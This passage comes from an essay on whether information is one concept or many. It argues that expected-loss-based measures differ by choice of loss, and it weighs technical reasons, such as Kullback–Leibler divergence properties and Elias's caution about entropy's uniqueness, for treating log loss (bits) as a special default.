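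### One scheme or many measures?

Nearly every entry in the table is an instance of one formula, the drop in the lowest expected loss. A deeper kind of monist can therefore claim that there is only one concept of information. Weight is a single concept even though an object weighs less on the Moon than on Earth. On this view, the loss and the permitted rules can likewise vary while the definition of information stays fixed. This monism has content because it excludes measures that people have seriously proposed, including impact and the members of the Sharma–Mittal family that give some questions a negative value. It also explains why so many measures share the same arithmetic.

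The pluralist's best answer is that the formula produces no number until someone chooses the settings, and that different settings can reverse the rankings. The comparison with weight fails here, because the heavier of two objects on Earth is also the heavier on the Moon. Test B can be better than test A for one doctor and worse for another with the same patient and the same beliefs. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* takes the pluralist side. It finds "no fundamental reason" why Shannon's should be the only sensible notion for learning and inference, and it prefers studying translations between measures to looking for a master one.

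The deeper monist is right that the measures share a definition, but they still give different numbers, as the pluralist says, and people use those numbers to choose tests, questions and datasets. On either view, anyone who says how much information a dataset contains has to name a loss, so the deeper monism doesn't support the claim that Shannon information is the only sensible measure.

To defend bits, a monist has to show instead that log loss is special within the family, and there is good evidence that it is. Csiszár noted that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only φ-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence when applied directly to the probabilities of the outcomes. Regret under an honest score is always a Bregman divergence. With three or more outcomes, log loss is also the only loss whose benefit survives merging. Painsky and Wornell cite an inequality by Zhang that uses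 the Kullback–Leibler divergence to bound the square of a forecaster's extra error rate under zero-one loss, so a forecaster who does well in bits can't do very badly at guessing.

These facts make bits a good default for people who will recode, merge and pass on their data without knowing who will use it. But they concern changes in how people represent the outcomes, and some problems, such as the example of the doctor with two conditions and two drugs, involve no such changes. Williamson and Cranko quote the information theorist Peter Elias, who warned in 1983 that the proof of entropy's uniqueness for communication doesn't carry over to fields where no issue of encoding or representation arises.
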